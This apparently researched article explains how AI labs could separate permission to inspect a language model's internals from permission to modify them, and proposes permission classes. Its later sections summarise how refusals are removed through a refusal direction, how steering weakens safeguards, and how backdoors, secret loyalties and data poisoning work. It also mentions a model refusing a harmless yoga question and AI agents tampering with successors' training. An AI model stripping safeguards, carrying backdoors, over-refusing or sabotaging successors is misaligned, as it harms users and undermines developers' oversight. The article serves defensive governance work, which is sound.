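# Separating authority to inspect an AI model's internals from authority to modify them

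## What it means to read or change a model's internals

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, consists of an enormous collection of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Ordinary users see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The developer's staff, and occasionally outside researchers, can also look at the numbers or alter them. Safety teams look at them to find out whether a model is lying or has recognised that it is being tested. They alter them to check what they think they found and to correct behaviour they dislike. Someone could use the same alterations to remove a model's refusals or plant a hidden loyalty in it.

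Most computer systems treat viewing and changing data as separate permissions. For example, a hospital clerk may be allowed to open a record that only a doctor can change. No AI lab appears to have published a complete scheme of this kind for its models' *internals*, the numbers a model computes with. *Read access* is permission to observe these numbers without changing what the model computes, and *write access* is permission to change them, either for one run or permanently.

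### Weights, activations and gradients

Nearly every current language model is a *transformer*. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is just a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it, and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in:

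h_next = h + f(h)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

The *weights* are the stored numbers that determine what f does. Training fixes them, and they stay the same whoever is typing. The *activations* are the values of h, along with the intermediate results inside each layer, while the model processes one particular input. They vanish when the run ends unless someone records them. (A *neuron* is one of those intermediate values inside a layer. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector of its own to h, in proportion to how active it is.)

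Suppose a developer picks a score L, such as how badly the model predicted the next word. The *gradient* ∇L gives, for every weight, how much L would change if that weight rose a little. Training consists largely of computing the gradient and then moving the weights in the opposite direction, W' = W − η∇L, where η is a small step size. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, count gradients among the things a researcher can inspect, as long as nobody applies the resulting update. Computing a gradient therefore counts as reading the model, which changes only when someone subtracts η∇L from its weights.

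No weight, activation or gradient means much by itself. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, but knowing that unit 512 pushes unit 90 upward by 0.013 doesn't help someone who doesn't know what either unit stands for. An activation is thousands of unlabeled numbers. A gradient shows which way to move the weights, but not what those weights were doing.

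The usual explanation for the trouble is *superposition*, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. This was close to consensus until recently but is now disputed. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model became active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once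 in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Even if that holds up, it doesn't make a large model easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Someone reading the largest model would therefore have that many labels to go through for each token, even if every label were clean. The study did not test Cammarata's 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plan to study separately.

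### Ways of reading

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, is high for one group and low for the other. Computing this score takes very little computation, but the probe's reliability depends heavily on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

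*AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for signs of falsification. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, so a randomly chosen deceptive case outscored a randomly chosen innocent one about 98% of the time. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A company monitoring millions of conversations would probably care more about that 18.9% detection rate than about the AUROC.

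A probe with poor sensitivity can still detect more than the alternatives. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of agents that sabotage their tasks, found that at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor running on the model Kimi K3 did. On the largest Qwen model in the comparison, the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points.

It can also be unclear what a probe has learned to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to produce the contrasting training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and they advise organisations to match probes to specific kinds of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that several tools their developers present as deception probes are effectively lie detectors because of their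 training data. The two differ because a model playing a role may state falsehoods without trying to deceive anybody.

A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't. It is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … (with nearly all the a's equal to zero),

and what it delivers is a list of candidate concepts active at that moment. The labels come afterwards, when a person or another model examines the texts on which a direction is most active and guesses what they share. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress, the training objective rewards reconstruction from few directions and is indifferent to whether anyone can interpret them, so a label may capture only something that tends to accompany the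 concept. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give a harsher warning. Both probing and sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing at all. And the case for building a dictionary has itself weakened, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the dictionary's directions.

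Another tool, available since May 2026, describes activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents the method, which trains two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the slot where a word's vector would normally go and writes four or five short snippets of text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and has to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

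Nothing in that objective calls for readable English. A string of gibberish that the reconstructor could decode would score just as well, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. The Anthropic team therefore began by training both copies on text summaries that Claude had written, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from where it started. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

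FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect recovery gives 1. The preliminary training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, the finished versions 0.6 to 0.8.

An auditor can read the resulting description without first having a hypothesis, and Anthropic has used such descriptions in its audits of new models before release. Auditors can trust the descriptions for themes but not for details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more often true. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), recommends confirming findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. The tool also needs a lot of compute because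 it generates around 500 tokens of description for each activation, so covering a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

Šekrst and Geld think there is a more fundamental problem than invented details. For example, a description might state that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right vector, so the second, which is the one an auditor cares about, could be false without hurting reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text, none about the model's reasoning.

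Later work gives the objection some support. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained these tools on the small model Qwen3-8B and tested their usefulness in several ways during training. On two of the tests, naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer and dating old prose, performance improved early and then declined while reconstruction kept getting better. A short final phase of training, in which a second model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, did make the checkable claims substantially more accurate. This helps with facts about the text, but it can't directly reward a true account of the model's reasoning when nobody can independently check what that reasoning was.

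An intervention would settle such a question. Šekrst and Geld's standard example is a 2025 experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which the prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers saw what looked like an internal representation of Texas on the way to the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the interpretation had been wrong, the swap would most likely have produced something else. This makes it harder to separate the authority to inspect from the authority to modify, because the best available way to check an interpretation is to make a small change to the model's internals.

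### Ways of changing

Suppose the activation at some layer is h = (2, 1, 0), although a real model's activation has thousands of numbers, and the direction v = (0, 1, 0) stands for a concept such as politeness. A probe along v computes h·v = 2×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and leaves the activation unchanged.

*Activation steering* adds a multiple of the direction during the run:

h' = h + αv

With α = 3 the activation becomes (2, 4, 0), and the same probe now reads 4. Every later layer works from the altered vector, so the model may well write something more polite. Removing a direction does the opposite. For a v of length 1,

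h' = h − (h·v)v

subtracts exactly as much of v as the activation contained, which leaves (2, 0, 0) and a reading of 0. No stored weight changed in either case. If the operator switches the intervention off, the next run is back to normal. (An operator could also build the same addition into the software that serves every customer. Then the effect would last, and the weight file would still be identical to the original.)

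The probe and the steering step used the same v. Real tools often have this double use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and their verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description so that it spoke of a mouse, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. Then they steered with it:

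h' = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The scaling makes the push proportional to the size of the original activation. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some completions were odd. Individual neurons can also be used for both detection and steering. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons that detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A vector that an auditor finds for detection can therefore give someone else most of what they need to control the model.

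*Weight editing* changes the stored numbers directly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. A rank-one edit replaces W by

W' = W + ukᵀ

where ukᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢkⱼ. The new output is W'x = Wx + (k·x)u. In words: the more the input resembles k, the harder the edit pushes the output along u, and inputs at right angles to k pass through untouched. Kevin Meng and colleagues used an edit of this shape in their 2022 method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite single facts. There k serves to pick out a subject, such as a famous tower, and u moves the output toward the new answer, such as a different city.

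The toy case extends to this. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, so that x = (2, 1, 0) gives h = (2, 1, 0). Choose u = (0, 3, 0) and k = (½, 0, 0). The edit changes a single stored number from 0 to 1.5, and the same input now gives (2, 4, 0), the same result as steering. But nobody has to be present to apply the edit, because the altered number affects every later user until someone restores the old file. The output for (0, 1, 5) stays the same, while the output for (4, 0, 1), which may have nothing to do with the purpose of the edit, becomes (4, 6, 1). Real edits can also change the outputs for unrelated inputs when k overlaps with them.

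A rank-one edit can also make the removal of a direction permanent. Replacing W with W − v(Wᵀv)ᵀ, which sets u = −v and k = Wᵀv, removes the direction v from everything the matrix outputs. Turning a temporary experiment into a lasting change can therefore take very little additional math.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of examples. It repeatedly applies the gradient update W' = W − η∇L, which may shift a large share of the weights slightly each time. The developer chooses the examples and the score, and the procedure finds the changes, so fine-tuning is the easiest method to aim at a broad behaviour and probably the hardest to inspect afterwards. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone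 who tested only the models' answers would have concluded that it was gone.

### Four ideas from computer security

Security engineers would describe the concerns these operations raise as confidentiality and integrity. *Confidentiality* means keeping information from people who have no right to it. For a model, that information includes the weights, which are valuable in themselves, and the activations, which can reveal what a user typed. *Integrity* is the assurance that nobody has changed the model secretly or without authority. A probe in the wrong hands threatens only confidentiality. Threatening integrity requires a steering vector, an edit or a fine-tuning run, and a breach affects people who have never heard of the person responsible.

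*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Bucknall and Trager apply much the same idea to outside researchers, which they call minimal sufficient access, and their catalogue of access types lists inspecting and modifying separately. *Separation of duties* is the rule that no single person can both make a sensitive change and approve it. An engineer who fine-tunes a model and also signs off on its testing could hide a bad change or miss one.

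Under these principles, someone who only runs probes does not need permission to edit weights. But the two kinds of access are hard to separate completely. An auditor who is never allowed to intervene on a model often can't distinguish a correct interpretation of its internals from a merely plausible one, as the Dallas experiment shows. And anyone who can copy the full set of weights can modify the copy on their own machine, though the original stays unchanged. Why, then, should permission to inspect not include permission to modify? And when a task does require some modification, how much should be allowed, and to which copy of the model?

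## Sorting operations into permission classes

Dividing these powers first requires a list of what people do to a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager published one in 2023, then used it to code 66 AI safety papers and discussed access with 12 researchers.

### Inspecting and modifying

The five categories are sampling, inspecting, modifying, fine-tuning and background material such as training data. Sampling and background material mostly don't involve the model's internals. Sampling covers sending prompts, seeing the probabilities of possible next tokens and choosing how the model picks among them.

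Inspecting has five entries:

- parameters, which is their word for the weights
- activations, together with attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones)
- gradients
- embeddings and the residual stream, meaning the vectors that enter the first layer and pass between layers (the h of the earlier formulas)
- custom functions, meaning any calculation on the other four that leaves their values alone

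A probe is the standard custom function. The researcher may not need to see the activations, since a lab could run the probe and return only the score.

The list for modifying is the same except that it omits gradients and its custom functions overwrite the values they work on. Gradients are probably missing because applying them is training, which falls under fine-tuning. The catalogue therefore has two routes to changed weights, direct modification and fine-tuning. The distinction makes sense in a survey of research methods, but it matters less to someone granting permissions.

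Bucknall and Trager also point out that modifying a model doesn't require inspecting it. In an *ablation*, a researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average value, and observes what the model does without it. The researcher can do this without learning the component's original value. A lab could therefore grant permission to modify a model without granting permission to inspect it, or the reverse.

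Interpretability researchers often want to both inspect and modify a model's internals. Of the 25 interpretability papers in the sample, 14 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine studied open models and two used a mixture. None relied on a developer's remote interface alone. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Another thought a lab could let outsiders map where a model processes a fact without showing them the numbers, while a third expected even that to reveal much of the architecture. The sample ends in April 2023, when most interpretability work used toy models, so the proportions may well have changed.

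### Where later frameworks put the same operations

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, combine these styles of access with the parts of a model and the groups of people who might want access. A decision then takes the form "this group may inspect this part". They propose no tiers, and they worry that a single spectrum of access suggests that uses grow evenly with each step. They don't say where activations or gradients belong.

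Two proposals from January 2026 do use tiers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access for outside evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also observe activations and fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds gradients, fine-tuning with a loss function L of the evaluator's choice, and "full access" to activations, which includes changing them. An evaluator who needs only gradients would therefore also get permission to change activations.

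Their three recommended access levels, AL1 to AL3, roughly follow these depths. Oddly, AL2 includes fine-tuning but not access to activations, which first appears at AL3. So an evaluator at AL2 could retrain a copy of the model on almost anything but couldn't run a probe on it.

Letting outsiders fine-tune a model at a lower access level than viewing its activations and gradients looks backwards to someone worried about tampering, but makes more sense to someone worried about theft. A fine-tuning service can return only text, whereas activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning at the level they call the state of the art partly because companies had already offered it to outsiders.

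*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors get black-box access at the first level, grey-box at the second and white-box at the third. The glossary defines white-box access as "full visibility" into the weights and all other internals, so the definition covers only reading. An appendix lists fine-tuning, model internals and weights separately but doesn't assign them to levels, and the main text mentions both seeing a model's weights and modifying the model as forms of deep access. An auditor promised white-box access couldn't tell from this definition whether they were allowed to steer the model, whereas the scale of Charnock and colleagues would clearly allow it.

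| Framework | Activations | Gradients | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Inspecting to view, modifying to change | Inspecting | A category of its own |
| Kembery and colleagues | Not placed | Not placed | A style of its own |
| Charnock and colleagues, depths | Grey-box to observe, white-box to change | White-box | Grey-box on custom data, white-box with a custom loss |
| Charnock and colleagues, levels | AL3, to view and change | AL3 | AL2 on custom data, AL3 with a custom loss |
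| Brundage and colleagues | Some use of internals at AAL-2, full visibility at AAL-3 | Full visibility at AAL-3 | Listed separately, with no level |

### Five classes from four questions

The tiers rank people by how deeply they can access the model. To protect a model's integrity, a lab also needs to know what an operation does to the model and whom it affects. Four questions cover most of this: whether the operation alters the computation, whether the alteration persists, whether it reaches users, and whether the developer can undo it.

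The answers suggest five permission classes. These are a synthesis, and none of the frameworks above uses them.

| Class | Alters the computation? | Persists? | Reaches users? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | No | No | No | Nothing to undo |
| Intervene on a test copy | Yes | At most until the lab deletes the copy | No | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| Intervene on a live model | Yes | Until a set end date | Yes | Yes, for future runs |
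| Change stored weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, once deployed | Yes, with a clean checkpoint |
| Release | Not by itself | Up to the recipient | Up to the recipient | No |

A *test copy* is an isolated instance of the model that serves no users and the lab deletes after use. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. "Undo" refers only to the state of the model, since nobody can take back an answer a customer has already acted on.

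*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) also compares methods by reversibility, and describes fine-tuning as hard to reverse and steering as easy. Fine-tuning is hard to reverse for someone who has only the altered model, because the new weights contain no record of the old ones. But a lab that kept the previous checkpoint can reload it, so for a lab, reversibility depends mostly on keeping good backups and noticing when the model needs restoring.

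Persistence also depends on where someone stores the change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start with a steering vector v and convert it into small edits to individual neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). Each edit has the form

ΔW = λuk^T, with u along v and k along W^Tv.

These are the same directions as in the edit that permanently removes a concept, but a formula sets the strength λ separately for each component. A positive λ strengthens components that on average push toward v, and a negative λ weakens those that push against v. The conversion needs no further training.

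If a lab required approval for weight edits but not for permanent steering, staff could easily get around the rule by using steering instead. A steering vector that stays on for every customer should therefore need the same permission as a change to the stored weights, even though it leaves the weight file untouched. The live-model class would then cover only temporary changes, such as a one-day trial.

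Copying a file for release doesn't alter any computation, so the first question alone would put release in the same class as running a probe. The fourth question separates the two.

### Hard cases

*Activation patching* is a change a researcher makes to learn about a model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and word position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the behavior in the new context. A real study repeats this across many layers,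 positions and pairs of prompts.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends measuring the effect with a difference in scores, which is often more informative than the probability of one word. Here that would be

D = z(Paris) − z(Rome),

where z is the model's raw score for a word before it computes probabilities. Suppose D is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the patch. The patch has moved D by 6 out of a possible 8, so it has recovered three quarters of the difference.

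The first two runs need only permission to observe. The third alters the computation, so it needs permission to intervene on a test copy. Operations should be classified by what they do rather than by their stated purpose, because a saboteur can also describe an experiment as research.

Patching only the researcher's own request on a machine that is also serving customers probably belongs in the live-model class, unless the lab can show that the requests are isolated from each other. The patch should not affect customers if the software works, but a mistake in selecting the request could alter someone else's answer.

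Computing a gradient requires only permission to observe, as long as nobody applies the update. That condition matters because ordinary training software computes the gradient and applies it in two consecutive commands. Charnock and colleagues reserve gradients for white-box access partly because gradients can help outsiders reconstruct a model. That gives labs a good reason to limit who gets them, but computing one doesn't modify the model.

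Steering can also be part of a safety test. An evaluator might suppress the direction that represents "this is a test" and check whether the model behaves worse without it. Charnock and colleagues include interventions on activations among the methods that can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting alone misses. On an isolated instance, this is a test-copy intervention. If a lab ran the same experiment on 1% of real conversations, it would be intervening on a live model. Even on a test copy, the result describes an altered model that no customer will use, and the steering may have caused the bad behavior, so the evaluator should also run the unsteered model on the same tasks, and preferably a version steered in an irrelevant direction.

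A researcher might fine-tune a private copy of a model to test whether hazardous knowledge that a developer tried to remove comes back after a little training. This changes the copy's stored weights, sometimes for weeks, but it still counts as intervening on a test copy, provided the copy stays on the lab's servers, serves no users and has a deletion date. Putting the copy into production later requires permission to change stored weights, and the original approval shouldn't carry over. A business that fine-tunes a model through a developer's service and offers the result to its customers needs that permission from the start, because its version will reach users.

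Reading and changing are hardest to separate when someone has the weights file. Bucknall and Trager's catalogue lists viewing the weights first under inspecting, but someone who can view and record all of them has a copy of the model. They can then run, steer, retrain and share it using their own computers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a thief can use stolen weights without the company's safeguards, and Kembery and colleagues warn that nobody can retract a model once the public can download it.

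Viewing weights has to be split into two permission classes, observation and release. It is observation if a program examines the weights on the developer's servers and returns only a chart or an average to the person who requested it. It is release if the weight file leaves the developer's control, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator with a contract. The contract makes misuse less likely, but the developer still can't take back every copy. The boundary also depends partly on how much a person observes. Kembery and colleagues note that users may be able to extract information about one part of a model through their access to another, so a developer may need to limit how much one person can observe in total.

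### Whether reading and changing can be divided at all

There is a serious argument that this division is artificial, because observation alone usually can't establish what a model's internals do, as the Dallas experiment suggested.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to explain why observing a model's internals isn't enough to show what causes its behaviour. Suppose a probe on one layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but the layer may not produce it, because an earlier layer might represent some other concept that influences both the probed layer and the refusal. To find out, a researcher has to change the layer and see whether the refusals change. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one,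 which takes a magnet because the two look and weigh the same.

If that is right, an auditor who may only observe will often find only correlations. A lab that wants findings it can act on has to let the auditor make some changes to the model, and it is then unclear how much of the separation remains.

The argument works well against a scheme with only read and write permissions, but it doesn't show that the auditor needs to touch the model customers use. A copy with the same weights does the same arithmetic on the same input, so an experiment on the copy also tests the claim about the original. The researchers who replaced Texas with California inside Claude Haiku 3.5 could have learned just as much from an isolated instance. An auditor needs permission to observe and permission to intervene on a test copy, and neither lets them alter a customer's answer.

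This reply seems basically right, but one of several remaining problems is that the copy may differ from the product. A deployed system also has instructions from the developer, filters, tools and sometimes several models that share the work. Brundage and colleagues use *configuration drift* for changes in this surrounding system that can make an audit's conclusions out of date. From their second assurance level upward, they want auditors to check statistically that the company deployed the model they examined. That should help catch a substituted model, but auditors would still have to check the filters and tools separately.

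Intervening also gives weaker evidence than the argument suggests. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched activation is the only cause, and a failed one doesn't prove that it is irrelevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that patching along a chosen direction can be misleading, because the behavior may not depend on that direction. Joshi and colleagues add that an intervention that changes refusals under the tested conditions may not do so for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). An auditor with a test copy could therefore still reach a wrong explanation.

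Finally, deleting a test copy doesn't delete what someone learned from it. A steering vector that works on the copy will also work on the live model for anyone permitted to apply it there. Any text the copy produced also survives. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Confining changes to a test copy protects customers from tampering, but whoever has permission to change the copy can still misuse it.

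### Sample requests

These classifications assume that test copies stay on the developer's own servers. A request that combines two operations needs both permissions.

| Request | Permission needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run a lie-detection probe on stored conversations | Observe | The probe leaves the activations unchanged |
| Compute a gradient on 100 harmful prompts and discard it | Observe | Nobody applies the update |
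| Run a program that returns summary statistics about the weights | Observe | The weights themselves stay on the server |
| Save activations from one run and patch them into another | Observe, and intervene on a test copy | Only the patched run alters the computation |
| Suppress a model's recognition of tests during a safety evaluation | Intervene on a test copy | The steered model serves no users |
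| Fine-tune a private copy for two weeks, then delete it | Intervene on a test copy | The change ends with the copy |
| Steer 1% of customer conversations for one day | Intervene on a live model | The change reaches users but has an end date |
| Leave a steering vector on for all customers | Change stored weights | The effect is as lasting as a weight edit |
| Correct one fact in the production model with a rank-one edit | Change stored weights | Every later user gets the edited model |
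| Move a fine-tuned test copy into production | Change stored weights | A temporary experiment becomes the product |
| Send the full weights to an outside evaluator's servers | Release | The developer can't reliably take the copy back |

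## What misuse each power makes possible

A chat model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still contain the knowledge. Developers usually train refusals into a model after it has acquired most of its knowledge, and someone with write access can often remove them.

### Removing refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. A small weight edit made the removal permanent, and for a 70-billion-parameter model this cost less than $5 of computing.

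The edit did little other damage. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because it asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss.

The edit's success varied by model. On 159 harmful requests, it succeeded 84% of the time on Qwen 14B but only 4% on Llama-2 70B when Llama received its developer's default safety instructions. Without those instructions, the Llama figure rose to 63%, which is the more relevant number because someone who holds the weights can leave the instructions out.

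Later work complicated the explanation but did not much reduce the threat. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 kinds of refusal with geometrically distinct directions, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Some newer models resist this kind of editing better than their predecessors, but a lab can't assume that its own will. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested five pairs of older and newer open models with 972 harmful prompts. After removal methods based on refusal directions, the newer models kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. A different method, run only once per model, gave a range from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young also gave every method the same limited search budget, so a more patient attacker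 might do better. In one experiment that Young reviews, an attacker with 96 attempts still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% when there was no defence.

### Steering that weakens safeguards by accident

A person has to want refusals gone to make the edit that Arditi and colleagues describe. Steering can weaken refusals when nobody intends it.

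Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. In their main experiment, they gave Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B 100 harmful requests while adding each of 1,000 random directions, none selected for its meaning or effect, to the activations. Without steering, the models complied with 0% of the requests. With a random direction added, the Llama model complied with 17% on average and the Qwen model with 10%.

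In one experiment, researchers steered Llama3.1-8B with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, the sort of labelled direction a product team might use to adjust a model's style. The model complied with an average of 11% of harmful requests, and 668 of the directions led to harmful answers on at least five requests. The most damaging direction, labelled "brand identity", led to harmful answers on 49 requests. A reviewer who approved steering vectors by their labels would have had no reason to reject it.

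Korznikov and colleagues also report that labelled directions raise compliance 2 to 4 points more than random ones. This claim is weaker because it comes from one request on one model. In the larger experiment, labelled directions averaged lower compliance than random ones on Llama3-8B (11% against 17%), but the model version and the layer also differed, so neither result settles which kind of direction raises compliance more.

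The steering was also strong, with an added vector 1.5 to 2 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. Someone who wanted slightly friendlier answers might use a much shorter one. But the "brand identity" direction also produced harmful answers through a public steering service at its default settings.

A later audit partly explains this. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and openness, then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak prompt, the shifts were usually under 15 points. A vector's intended effect was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. For example, steering toward anti-LGBTQ answers made the models harder to jailbreak.

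A better guide was the angle between the steering vector v and the refusal direction r, which Li and colleagues measured by the cosine

cos(v, r) = v·r / (‖v‖‖r‖).

A value near 1 means that v pushes toward refusal, and a negative value means that v pushes away from it. In five of the six models, this number explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed the success of one simple jailbreak, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. Removing the part of v that lay along r consistently reduced the effect on safety.

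Korznikov and colleagues concluded that screening for dangerous directions was practically infeasible, because a direction that got a model to comply with one harmful request often failed on others. But the cosine between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction is a quick first check, and a reviewer can compute it with permission only to observe. It wouldn't replace testing the steered model, since it failed on one model in six and refusal may involve several directions. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even vectors learned from harmless data, such as those that make a model write in a fixed data format, substantially increased jailbreak success. A lab should therefore require a safety test for any steering that reaches users, even if its purpose is harmless.

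### Sabotage, triggers and secret loyalties

Removing refusals mostly helps the person who does it, but other changes turn a model against people who trust it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides these attacks into two kinds. *Sabotage* makes a model worse at its work, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run, while *subversion* makes it advance the attacker's interests.

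Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. The mildest is a systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by repeatedly asking the model about politics. With a *backdoor*, the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger (a certain phrase or situation) causes it to do something harmful, such as write insecure code. The most serious form is a sophisticated *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests in many situations, without a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency for this last form but might acquire them soon.

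Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker. Nation-states are the most likely, because they have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations. Insiders, including executives who can override security controls, are moderately likely. Misaligned AI agents might tamper with the training of their successors. Terrorist groups are moderately likely to try, but probably only with crude methods. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because stealing weights or running ransomware pays better.

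All of these attackers could work through training data, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the main route. An outsider can publish poisoned text and hope that a developer collects it. They cite a finding by Alexandra Souly and colleagues that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models did not require many more documents, so the poisoned share of the training data could become extremely small. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, whose text, placed in public code repositories, later let users bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

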